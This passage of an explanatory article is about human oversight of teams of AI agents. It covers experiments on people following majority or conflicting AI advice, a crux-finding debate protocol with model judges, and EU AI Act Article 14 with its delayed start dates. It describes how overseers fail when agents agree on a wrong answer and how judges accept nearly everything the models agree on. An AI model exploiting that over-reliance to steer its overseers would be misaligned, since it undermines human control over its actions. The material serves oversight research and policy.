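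With five advisers, a 4–1 split still improved people's accuracy on every task, but a 3–2 split did not significantly improve it on any. Some participants found disagreement confusing. One said they followed the advisers because "the majority seemed more correct".

This result should worry an overseer of AI agents, because the advisers were far from independent. They were decision trees, simple chains of yes-or-no tests, that Tsuchiya and Baba trained on samples from the same 500 cases. The participants were not experts, and nothing serious depended on their answers, so professional overseers may behave differently. Still, many participants gave up a correct answer after seeing the advice, despite the common safeguard of making everyone commit to an answer first.

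Showing people the disagreement may not help either. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) studied advice from a single AI system that draws on several kinds of input. Participants followed the advice more when they could see that the system's parts agreed, but seeing that the parts disagreed did not change their decisions. The disagreement was potentially useful, because participants tended to override wrong advice more often in cases where the parts disagreed. Showing the disagreement may have had no effect because the display gave participants no reason to treat it as a warning.

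If the same is true of separate agents, displaying K = 0.42 beside a recommendation will achieve little. The display would need to explain what the number means for the decision, for example: "If agent 1 is right, this change is safe. If agent 2 is right, approving it costs at least 20. Check whether the tests cover the payment code." The participants in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment saw verdicts and reasons but not belief and plausibility, so their results don't show how people would read an interval such as 0.31 to 0.52. A reader could easily mistake it for a margin of error or take its midpoint as the probability. A direct test would give people merged reports in both forms and compare their decisions, not just their ability to define the terms.

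### Giving the overseer a smaller question

A person who has a few minutes may do better with one specific question than with two long reports. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested a way to find that question. Two AI models that disagree look for the *crux*, the premise or step their disagreement depends on. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and they repeat this until they agree or run out of turns. A weaker model acts as judge, reading the discussion and deciding on an answer. On expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time after these discussions, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate in which each model had to defend its first answer.

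The judges were models, so the result may not carry over to people. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the two models are honest, and they include only questions on which at least one of them starts with the right answer. Their analysis identifies the main risk. In simplified form:

judge's accuracy ≈ share of cases where both models end up right + share where they still disagree × chance that the judge then picks the right answer

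Suppose the models agree on the right answer in 50% of cases, agree on a wrong one in 20%, and disagree in 30%. A judge who picks correctly in half of the disagreements is right in 65% of cases overall. Even a judge who resolved every disagreement correctly would reach only 80%, because the judge accepts nearly everything the models agree on. An overseer could therefore ask agents to identify the crux of their disagreement, but should check it personally and treat any agreement as a claim that still needs evidence. For the two software reviewers, the crux might be whether the tests cover the changed code, which a person can look up in the log.

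### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act contains a specific rule on human oversight. As the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for failures
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the law calls automation bias
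- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system at all
- intervene or stop the system safely

The measures must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some uses in policing and border control are exempt from this rule.

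Article 14 requires a system to make this awareness possible, but it sets no limit on how often overseers may follow wrong advice. The experiments above suggest that awareness may not be enough. To meet the rule's purpose, a provider could test its display on real overseers, using cases where the agents all agree and are wrong.

The rule does not apply yet. An amending law that the Council of the EU (2026) approved in June moved the starting date to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, in areas such as education and the administration of justice, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Most high-risk systems on the market before the relevant date will have to comply only if their design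 changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Many teams of AI agents may fall outside Article 14. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones. They also argue that the Act's approach to oversight seems poorly suited to systems meant to work largely without people. A company whose agents review ordinary software changes may therefore have no duty under Article 14 to keep a person in charge of the decision, and would have to set its own rules for when to approve, block or investigate.
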